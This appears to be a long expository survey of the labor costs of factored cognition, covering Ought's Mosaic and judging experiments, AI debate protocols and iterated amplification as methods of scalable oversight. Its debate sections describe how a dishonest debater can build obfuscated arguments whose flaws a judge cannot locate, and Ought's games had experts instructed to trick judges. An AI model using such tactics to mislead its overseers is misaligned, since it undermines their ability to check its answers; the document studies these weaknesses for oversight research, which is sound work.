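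One participant described the same contrast. On some problems he found a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading took up his entire turn. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task he could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

How quickly a chain's total time grows therefore depends on whether the notes keep getting longer. Suppose every turn adds one minute of reading for all later players. The first player has ten useful minutes, the second nine, and the eleventh none. The chain can then do at most 55 minutes of useful work, so adding players will not solve a problem that needs an hour. If players instead keep the notes short enough to read in four minutes, each turn has six useful minutes. A 90-minute problem then takes 15 players and 150 minutes, an overhead factor of 1.7,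 and the factor stays the same for longer problems.

Some players marked which notes others could skip, kept lists of next steps, wrote tests for parts of the program, and sometimes spent a turn just cleaning up. This left less time for the problem, and it took people several attempts to see that leaving things in good order for the next player could matter more than making progress themselves. In a comment on the 2020 post, Goldhaber said he had learned a good deal from the experiment about designing such software, but not very much about factored cognition. He couldn't tell whether the failures were due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

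### Comparisons with a control group

Neither of Ought's experiments compared the same work done with and without splitting it. Crowd work researchers have made this comparison, though mostly with tasks that are easier to divide.

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down* (2015), had 110 people do small tasks both whole and in pieces. Adding up a receipt took about 42 seconds longer when participants saw one line at a time and had to enter a running total after each. Sorting seven lines by comparing pairs was also slower than dragging them into order. Transcribing 30 seconds of speech in five parts took no significant extra time, possibly because people given the whole recording already paused it as they worked. Participants made fewer errors with the pieces in all three tasks, so some of the extra time improved accuracy. Each person did all of their own pieces, so the measured times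 don't include explaining the work to someone else.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza randomly assigned 28 developers to work on parts of a small web service, either alone or in groups of seven. Members of each group worked through short, self-contained jobs, such as adding one behavior to one function. The groups progressed 5.76 times as fast as a single developer, but each member was 1.3 times less productive, so the overhead factor was 1.2 to 1.3.

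That is far below Mosaic's 12, but the comparison leaves out the work of designing the program so that it could be split, which the groups didn't have to do. The developers who worked alone also started with an unfamiliar project and took 164 minutes of a four-hour session to complete a first contribution, compared with 44 minutes in the groups. The groups would probably have done worse in a comparison with someone who already knew the code.

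The closest match to Mosaic's reading questions is a more recent study. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, recruited 40 crowd workers to answer questions that depend on more than one fact, such as where the 40th president of the United States was born. They also timed the separate steps:

| Step | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the full question directly | 97.2 s | 80.2% |
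| Break it into simpler questions | 20.2 s | 78.2% |
| Answer simpler questions written in advance | 138.8 s | 84.1% |
| Combine answers supplied by the researchers | 9.2 s | 97.3% |

Workers took less than 30 seconds in total to break up a question and combine the answers. Most of the time went to answering the simpler questions, which took longer than answering the original. This is probably because each simpler question came with the same 10 to 20 paragraphs as the original, so splitting the question didn't reduce the reading.

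It isn't clear whether the 138.8 seconds cover one simple question or all the simple questions from one original question. If they cover all of them, the steps take 168 seconds in total, an overhead factor of 1.7. If they cover only one and each original has two, the total is 307 seconds and the factor is 3.2. Splitting might also make the answers less accurate. If there are two simple questions, errors are independent and answers are combined with 97.3% accuracy, the final answer would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 80% for direct answers.

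These estimates are rough because nobody carried a question through all the steps and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Still, they suggest that a single level of splitting increases the work by much less than a factor of 12. Mosaic's participants had to split their subquestions again, with 90 seconds for each workspace, so they could end up repeating the reading and explaining many times.

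### One point on a curve

These results don't show how the labor required grows with difficulty. The SAT questions were all roughly the same size, and Ought gave one range for all of them. The Project Euler problems vary more, but four solutions are too few to relate labor to solo time.

A second data point for Mosaic follows almost by definition, because a question that takes one person 90 seconds fits into a single workspace and should have an overhead factor of about 1. A 7.5-minute question is 5 times as long but takes 60 times the labor, 90 minutes instead of 1.5. If that trend continued, labor would grow like n^2.5, and each doubling of solo time would multiply it by almost 6.

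But the jump could come mostly from having to decompose the problem at all, with the factor staying near 12 after that. A 40-hour week of solo work would then take 480 labor hours, which an organization could easily pay for. On the steeper trend it would take about 3.5 million, which an organization almost certainly could not pay for. Both extrapolations fit the SAT sessions equally well.

Distinguishing a constant factor from a steeper trend would require questions with measured solo times of, say, 5, 20 and 80 minutes, the same workers and limits for each, and enough time for every tree to finish. If the labor were always 12 times the solo time, one 80-minute question would take 16 labor hours, about a third of what Ought used in all seven sessions. On the steeper trend, it would take over 600 labor hours.

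Ought didn't run that experiment. After a few more attempts, it decided that breaking down any interesting task to produce an answer "requires extremely large trees of work" (Ought, *What we do and why*, 2019). This was one reason it switched in March 2019 to factored evaluation, in which experts supply the answers and the tree of work is used only to check them.

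## Human judges checking expert answers, 2019–2020

Ought illustrated the difference between factored evaluation and its earlier approach, factored generation, with the task of listing the nouns in a sentence. A worker in a generation experiment has to return the list, while a judge in an evaluation experiment chooses between two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat".

### Why Ought changed course

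Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation for four reasons, one of which was that generation needed "extremely large trees of work." Oracles could replace the easy subtrees, but someone still had to choose which subtrees to expand. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails. In such a setup, experts supply most of the answers and workers check the doubtful ones, which is already close to factored evaluation.

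The other reasons don't depend on tree size. If experts or trained models can already answer a question well and somebody can check their answer, rebuilding it from small pieces wastes effort. Checking is also often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. Finally, a judge's choice between two answers ranks them, so developers can use it as a reward in training. A demonstration gives a model one good answer to copy, but if the model can't copy it exactly, the demonstration doesn't rank its imperfect attempts.

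How much work this saves depends on the question. A finished Sudoku has 27 rows, columns and boxes, and a different person could check each one. Few open-ended questions come with such a list, so the judges have to find out what needs checking, and that search can itself grow into a large tree.

### The rules of the game

Ought began with reading questions, such as what a reviewer on the music website Pitchfork thinks of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, a little over 100 words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts could read all of it. In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller said that Ought told one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with a plausible answer that anyone who had read the full review would recognize as wrong. Neither expert could lie about quotes or where they appear in the text.

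The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge had to pick the honest answer under the same rules. The recursion stopped wherever a judge chose without asking anything.

Stuhlmüller's example was an article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. One expert claims the plan could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it, and the other claims it had fundamental problems. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. She asks how strong that argument is. A second judge takes over this question and asks whether the show's makers thought the method would work at full scale. A third judge sees two answers with quotes from the article, and can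 choose between them without knowing anything else about the project. One quote is about pykrete being bulletproof, and in the other the makers doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier this way.

That path has three judges, but the rules allow far more. If every judge asks all six questions, the number of judging tasks grows sixfold at each level, so a tree of depth 3 has 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 nodes. Each node needs two expert answers and a judgment, which makes 777 pieces of work in all. A judge who asks a question, reads the reply and then asks another adds more turns.

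### A tree that ran for over two months

One of Ought's trees ran for more than two months without an answer at the root. By then 22 participants had completed or taken on 195 assignments, and judges had asked 42 subquestions. Ought called it an extreme example. Yet a full tree of only depth 2 would have as many subquestions under the six-question rule, although this tree may well have been deeper and narrower.

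The tree had 43 nodes, including the root, and about 4.5 assignments per node. At that rate, a full tree of depth 3 would take almost 1,200 assignments. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the 43 nodes were unfinished.

Ought had plenty of labor. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, and the advertised rate for contractors was $25 an hour. At 15 minutes per assignment, the unfinished tree would have taken about 49 hours, a third of the participants' weekly total. At an hour per assignment, it would have taken them less than a week and a half. The full depth-3 tree would have taken all of them about two weeks at 15 minutes per assignment.

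Most of the two months must therefore have been spent waiting. The tree averaged about three assignments a day. Participants each worked about two and a half hours a week, on their own schedules, and presumably had other trees to work on. A judge who had asked a question couldn't decide until the judges below her had finished, so each level added another round of waiting. Faster scheduling would have considerably reduced the time this tree took, but a larger tree would still have needed its 1,200 assignments.

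An unfinished tree was also of little use as an experiment. Ought wanted to know whether a given way of asking questions reliably leads the root judge to the honest answer, and a tree with no decision at the root produced no result to count.

### Most Interesting Branch

To get trees to finish, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree to dispute, and each yields to the other's answers elsewhere. (Debate, a related proposal for supervising AI, rests on the same idea.)

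At depth 3, judging a single path takes four judgments, compared with 259 for the full tree. If every judge above the bottom still asks six questions, the experts answer 19 questions, including the root. At depth 10, the path takes 11 judgments, while the full tree has more than 72 million nodes. The number of judgments grows linearly with depth, and the branching factor affects only how many answers the experts write.

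The drawback is that nobody checks the rest of the tree. This matters little if every wrong answer at the root depends on a clearly false answer further down that the honest expert can find. It matters more if the malicious expert spreads the deception over six slightly misleading answers. Refuting one leaves the other five in place, and a judge may still find the overall case convincing.

The shorter game also hides ordinary mistakes. Suppose each judge picks the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently of the others. A path of four judgments then has a 4% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 93% for a tree of 259. Many of those mistakes wouldn't change the answer at the root, but a strategy that wins reliably on one path could still fail when judges work through the whole tree. Because the experts explore only one path, the game also no longer shows how large a complete tree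 would have been.

### Arguments written in advance

Ought had expected participants to discover good questioning strategies by playing. They mostly found tactics that suited the particular rules and the Pitchfork reviews, and Ought decided that its own staff should develop strategies instead. Early ideas included asking the experts for probabilities, having every judge start by asking for a method of comparing the two answers, and having the experts write out a complete argument before any judging began. The last of these fixes the size of the tree in advance, because judges no longer add questions to it.

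In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested step-by-step arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The same expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotes, and another expert picked out quotes that undermined each step. Judges saw one step without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence.

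Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges assessed whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others assessed whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. The method accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones:

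| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Total judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Judgments per tree | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Ought counts the quotes as a level, so a claim tree of depth 1 has only one workspace. A claim tree of depth 2 has one for the main claim and an average of 3.2 for the subclaims.

The steady rise in accuracy with depth is weak evidence of a real improvement, because Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. For each depth, it chose which percentile of the judgments would represent each step and how high that percentile had to be for the step to pass. It chose these settings to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones to less than a fifth of the claims accepted. Other settings gave accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55 at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have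 given an accuracy of 0.51.

Ought notes that the results don't establish a difference between depths 1 and 2. The counts are 33 correct out of 51 trees at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, a difference in accuracy equivalent to about two trees. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400. The 25 additional judgments per tree therefore produced no demonstrated gain in accuracy. Judges did better with quotes than without them. At depth 0, where they had no quotes, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

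Several of the errors occurred because the evidence didn't fit into a small tree. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but the expert writing the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters to show this. In other cases the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

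Judges also missed gaps in the reasoning when a single step was complicated. Ought proposed simpler steps and deeper trees, among other remedies, so making the method more accurate would also take more work.

### An estimate for depth 5

Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would reliably settle more claims than one of depth 2, and that judges could eventually evaluate claims about entire collections of books. It gave no figure for the labor. A rough estimate follows if every claim above the lowest level keeps 3.2 subclaims. The number of steps is then

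1 + 3.2 + 3.2² + 3.2³ + 3.2⁴ ≈ 152

With 7.5 judgments per step, the average at depth 2, such a tree would need about 1,100 judgments. This estimate is extrapolated from a single level of branching, and experts might write wider or narrower arguments about harder claims.

The judges' total time depends on how long each judgment takes. Two minutes seems plausible for reading a hundred words and writing a short explanation. On that assumption, the judges of a depth-2 tree spend about an hour on a review that one person could read in four or five minutes. That is roughly 14 times as long, even without counting the experts' work.

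A depth-5 tree would take about 37 hours of judging. That is far too long for a film review but could be worthwhile for a collection of books, because the number of judgments depends on the size of the argument and the judges never read the full text. One person reading ten books at eight hours each would need 80 hours. This comparison leaves out the experts, who also have to read the books, so the method saves time overall only if they already know the material or a model can do their part for little money.

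The estimate also assumes that 7.5 judgments per step would remain enough, which is doubtful. With the settings that gave an accuracy of 0.69, the method accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims. If the steps of a true argument were independent and equally likely to pass, each would have passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 150 steps would practically never pass. Simpler steps should raise the rate, but judges would have to pass each sound step 99.4% of the time to accept even the same 42% of true claims.

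### What disagreement costs

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought had expected to combine several judgments, a method called ensembling, mainly to smooth out occasional mistakes. But the claim trees showed that the result could depend on how the judgments were combined.

If judges agreed, one per step would be enough, and the 207 steps at depth 2 would have taken 207 judgments instead of 1,552. Because they disagree, every step needs several judges, which multiplies the total labor. At depth 5, disagreement raises the number of judgments from about 150 to 1,100.

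Having several judges per question multiplies the work much more when judges ask their own questions, as they did in Ought's earlier game, because each judge then needs separate subtrees, as in the HCH example. With three judges per question, each asking six different subquestions, a depth-3 tree grows from 259 nodes to 18,525 workspaces.

Adding judges also brings diminishing returns. If individual estimates are typically off by 30 percentage points in random directions, averaging nine judges reduces the error to about 10 points, and averaging 36 reduces it to about 5. Using 36 judges per step on a tree of 150 steps would take 5,400 judgments.

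Averaging judges' estimates removes only the errors that cancel out. In the claim-tree study, judges tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Ought therefore used low percentiles, which give the most skeptical judges more influence. But skeptical judges are sometimes wrong too, and a rule that lets them reject a step rejects sound arguments more often as the number of steps grows.

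Experienced judges face the problem too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that oversight methods based on decomposition usually assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They think experts will continue to disagree about some subtasks in AI safety research, and that reviewers also share biases. They still consider decomposition useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether this condition holds.

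Researchers who compare AI models using human ratings also have to decide how many people should rate each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, it can be better to use fewer items and have as many as 100 people rate each one. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how the same rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. A claim tree probably doesn't need that many, since its judges are looking for weak steps rather than a small difference between two models. But the judges can't save labor by skipping steps, because a skipped step may be the one that fails.

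Additional judges may help more by assessing each other's work than by voting. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 people multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. On high-school mathematics, individuals were right 66% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 82%. In a layered arrangement, also with five people, two answered the question, two compared those answers, and the fifth weighed the comparisons. This reached 91% with almost the same total labor, about 74 minutes per question against 73 for the vote. The layered arrangement also beat the vote on the other four tests, by 2 to 5 points.

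People in the upper layers saw the question and all the earlier work, so the experiment tested layers of review without the narrow view of the problem that defines factored cognition. Adding layers didn't always improve accuracy. When people reviewed a larger language model's work on harder mathematics questions, their accuracy fell from 70% to 66% with one more layer.

Ought had planned to find out whether deeper claim trees do better. In August 2022, it described its findings from the factored cognition experiments as "brittle" and highly dependent on assumptions about the task. When an experiment failed, the staff found it hard to tell whether the method was at fault or would have worked on a simpler task. By then they were building Elicit, a research assistant that gives the small questions to language models. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it could ask a model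 whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

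## Debate and checking a single path

In debate, two AI models argue about the answer to a question and a human judge decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. As in Ought's Most Interesting Branch, the judge follows one line of argument down to a claim simple enough to check. The full argument for the right answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but if both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, someone who can't evaluate a move in Go can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

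### One path through 7,776 leaves

Suppose the question is how many pages of a 7,776-page archive mention a certain company. One model, Alice, answers 212, and her opponent, Bob, disputes it. Alice has to divide the archive into six parts of 1,296 pages and give a count for each. The judge checks that the counts add up to 212. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one count is wrong, and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice splits that part into six in the same way, and they repeat this with parts of 216, 36 and 6 pages. After Bob's fifth choice only one page is left, and the judge reads it.

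The full tree has branching factor 6, depth 5 and 9,331 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, they take 2,333 hours. The judge visits six workspaces, five to check a sum and one to read a page, which takes an hour and a half. Another level would make the archive six times as long and add 15 minutes to the judge's work. In general, the judge takes about d steps for a tree with b^d leaves.

The debaters don't save work in this way. Alice can't give honest counts unless she knows what is on every page, and Bob can't tell which count is wrong without similar knowledge. Somebody still has to read the archive, although a model may do it far more cheaply than a person.

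### What optimal debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, a debate with polynomially many steps and a suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer. A judge with the same limits who only checks a proposed solution can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Weak HCH also reaches PSPACE when workers pass on the whole tape.

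The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power. One of the paper's examples is counting the primes up to 2^n. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until the judge has to test a single number. For n = 100 this takes 100 rounds, although the range contains about 10^30 numbers. But computing the correct counts would take the debaters roughly 10^15 steps, even with the best algorithm the paper cites. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

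Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to read. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with s logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's location and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. With a million gates, Alice writes a million bits and the judge reads about 23. No protocol can do much better, since the judge must read at least log₂ n bits for any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether debates between real language models scale this way is an open question.

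### Obfuscated arguments

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and Christiano tested this with human debaters on physics questions in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could locate the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

To construct such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then does the same for the subclaim itself. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. She doesn't know which assumptions are false, so she can't reveal which ones they are.

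Factoring is a cleaner example of a debate in which the judge could easily follow the path to the error, but the honest debater can't find it. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to know which one at every split he would have to factor the number. The judge would only have to follow about 1,024 choices, because the smaller factor lies below 2^1024 and each choice halves the range until a single candidate is left.

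If Bob has to guess where the flaw is, debate no longer saves the judge work. In a tree with 7,776 leaves and one flaw, a random path reaches the flaw once in 7,776 debates on average, so the judge checks about as many leaves as the tree has.

The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two of the honest argument trees from the physics debates had around 30 nodes with less than half of each tree expanded. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident. Even that confidence may not be enough for the whole argument, since small doubts add up over many steps, as in Ought's claim trees.

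Barnes and Christiano conclude that with polynomial-time debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose solutions a fast checker can verify with the help of random choices. In practice, an argument would have to be small compared with the computation available for training, or robust enough that a few flaws could not overturn it. Doubly-efficient debate assumes the argument is small enough to write out, and prover-estimator debate assumes it is robust.

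### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of an argument that a person could in principle check in full. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw in a claim that nobody has expanded. The honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

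The costs depend on T, the number of steps in the argument, and l, the length of a question to a human. Up to constant factors, the theorems give:

| Condition | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers are fixed, and the computation uses memory S | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Human answers are fixed, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
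| Human answers vary, with sensitivity K and cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, and the judge can read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. The honest debater always wins if human answers are fixed. If they vary, she still wins at least 60% of the time, so the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result. Similar bounds hold when the models propose the solution themselves, if the work of finding it isn't counted.

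K measures how much the conclusion depends on small shifts in human opinion. If the chance that a person says yes to any question changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of a positive conclusion changes by at most K points. The number of human judgments grows as K², so the method saves human work only when K is well below the square root of T. For an argument with 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100.

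A constant number of judgments can still be large. Suppose Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out because she estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about that study alone and compares the result with Alice's estimate. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million opinions, and the result must match her estimate to within 1/600. The protocol's constants are probably far from the best possible, but ordinary sampling would still take around 260,000 people to measure a proportion that precisely.

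The other limit is how much work the debaters must do. A model can feasibly write out the 9,331 nodes of the archive tree, but at depth 10 the tree has more than 72 million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when a model's own computation is short, a version of it that people can check may be too long for the model to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go back to exploring a single path but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

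Suppose one of six subclaims is false and neither model knows which. Bob gives each a 1/6 chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 1/6. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error there is at most 1/36. She therefore gains very little from a flaw that she can't locate.

An honest Alice needs to be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For b subclaims per level and depth d, the theorem has two parts:

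- **Honest prover:** if both conditions hold, Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Dishonest prover:** for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs on the order of b · 2^(3b) · n · d²/η² steps, each of which may consult Alice's model. Here n is the length of the question in bits, and η is the allowed error.

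Both parts come from the July 2026 version, which corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability. If the conditions fail only on a small share of questions, the honest prover's guarantee also fails only on a small share.

The judge checks one leaf per debate. Training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with b^d if Bob picks branches at random. Bob's own work is harder to keep small, because the error η must be well below 1/ρ^(d+1) or it hides the difference between honest and dishonest play. The bound on his work therefore grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), and it can grow more slowly than the number of leaves, b^d, only if ρ is below the square root of b. For b = 6, d = 5, ρ = 2 and a question of 1,000 bits, with η at a twentieth of 1/ρ^(d+1), the expression for the bound comes to about 6 × 10^16, while the tree has 7,776 leaves.

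This is only an upper bound, so a trained estimator might need far less. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to build one, because its procedure uses the true answers, which nobody has during training.

### How many paths the judge needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with the same stability condition. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion depends too much on individual answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. A false claim at the root loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

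Suppose a claim counts as true if at least four of its six subclaims are true. If Alice says that all six are true but the claim is false, at least three of her answers must be wrong. A random pick therefore finds a wrong answer at least half the time, which means ρ = 2. If the claim requires all six subclaims, one wrong answer is enough to sink it, and a random pick may find it only one time in six. With the same pattern on all five levels, the worst cases are:

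| The claim requires | Alice says are true | ρ | Average debates until Alice is caught | Debates for a 99% chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 6 | 2 | 32 | about 150 |
| 4 of 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 98 | about 450 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 | about 4,700 |
| 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 | 7,776 | about 35,800 |

The judge reads one leaf per debate, so in the last row the judge would read fewer leaves by reading the whole tree once. Alice also has to answer 30 subclaims in each debate, six at each level.

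Li and colleagues prove that about ρ^d human judgments are needed if the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. The bound counts Bob's queries and the judge's together, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks a single step but Bob has gone through every step.

A second debater may not be necessary for robust arguments. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a judge questions a single model. If the conclusion stays the same when a share ε of the human answers is wrong, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε judgments, provided the model's computing power is limited. In the first row of the table, at least 243 of the 7,776 leaves, or 1 in 32, would have to be wrong to overturn a true conclusion, so on the order of 32 judgments might be enough.

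These savings apply to questions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, such as whether most studies support a drug. In a mathematical proof, however, one false step can invalidate the whole argument. For claims that depend on every step being right, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write proofs a computer can check, so a human wouldn't need to judge that part of the tree.

### Experiments with short debates

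Recent experiments have mostly kept debates at a fixed length, so there is little evidence on how the judge's time grows with difficulty. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, so the judge had at most 600 words to read, which takes two or three minutes. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

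Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, come closest to comparing tasks by difficulty. They used the same short format for programming problems and logic puzzles. Alone, the judge models could solve 52% to 65% of the programming problems but only 13% or 29% of the puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts for both pairs of models tested on the puzzles, but for only one of the three pairs tested on programming. The harder tasks therefore didn't seem to need longer debates, although five pairs are too few to separate the effect of task difficulty from that of the models' abilities.

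Leaving out the rebuttals also made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from the critic's first response. These judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is useful for supervision with limited resources, but it doesn't test whether a debater can find a flaw five levels down.

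## Iterated Amplification and trained substitutes for subtrees

Debate saves the judge's time by leaving most of the tree unread. In Ought's 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller described reducing the human work in the tree itself by gradually handing it to software. The first stage was to store answers, the second to automate individual steps, and the third to train a model to replace whole subtrees.

### Reusing answers

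With memoization, a person sees a workspace only if nobody has handled an identical one before.

Suppose workers want to know how many different sequences n coin tosses can produce. Each worker asks how many sequences can follow heads and how many can follow tails, then adds the answers. Without memoization, the tree has about 2^n workspaces, or 1,048,575 for 20 tosses. Both subquestions are about n − 1 tosses, so every level repeats a single question, and memoization reduces the number of workspaces that need a person to 20.

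In the 1,024-page reading task, by contrast, every page is different, so no question repeats and all 2,047 workspaces remain. Memoization also misses questions that have the same meaning but different wording, and each rewording can start a new subtree.

A program that predicts what a person would do in a similar workspace could cover more cases, but it has to detect when its predictions are unreliable. If 1% of its actions were wrong, a fully automated binary tree of depth 20 would contain about 21,000 wrong actions. Ought studied such predictions in a separate project and, as of May 2018, had found it hard to make any useful ones.

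### Automating 90% of the steps

Stuhlmüller pointed out that even automating 90% of all actions isn't enough if the tree is exponentially large. In a binary tree, dividing the human work by ten saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 levels. For a tree of depth 20:

| Share of steps automated | Levels saved | Workspaces left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 209,715 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 20,972 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 2,097 |

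The human work still doubles with every further level, so a task four levels deeper more than cancels the first row's saving.

Replacing subtrees of a fixed size has the same limitation. If one model call can replace any subtree of depth 5, a tree of depth 20 shrinks to 65,535 workspaces and calls, but a tree of depth 21 still takes twice as many. To stop the growth, the model must be able to replace deeper subtrees as the task's tree gets deeper.

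### The amplify-and-distill loop

Stuhlmüller's solution is to pause after each amplification step and train a model on the result:

1. A person answers questions with two other people as helpers. Each answer takes three workspaces.
2. Developers distill the group's work into a model by training it on these questions and answers, so that one call replaces three workspaces.
3. The person answers new questions with two copies of the model as helpers. Each answer takes one workspace and two calls, but it approximates the work of seven people, because each copy stands in for three.
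4. Developers train a new model on these answers, and it replaces the old one as the helper.

After n rounds, the model stands in for a full binary tree of depth n. An answer in the twentieth round still takes only one workspace and two calls, while the tree the model imitates has 2.1 million workspaces.

Each round of the loop needs many training questions. With 10,000 per round, ten rounds take 300,000 workspaces and calls. A single tree of depth 10 has only 2,047 workspaces, so training reduces the total only if people want answers to at least about 150 such questions. Twenty rounds take 600,000, fewer than a single tree of depth 20, and 99 rounds take 3 million, compared with 10^30 for the corresponding tree. These figures exclude the computation used for training.

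This is why Ought was willing to consider very inefficient decompositions, such as listing every possible outcome to compute a probability. It hoped that nobody would ever have to run the whole tree. But a model that calls itself to answer a question has to run the tree every time.

### What has to hold

The loop works only if distillation is faithful. Stuhlmüller expected this to require techniques beyond imitation, including adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which a model fails, and tools for inspecting how the model reaches its answers. He thought that complex subjects would require much better methods than those of 2018, and that some would "almost certainly resist efficient distillation". A model call also does a limited amount of computation, so it can match an enormous tree only if there is a shortcut to the tree's answer, and some tasks have no shortcut.

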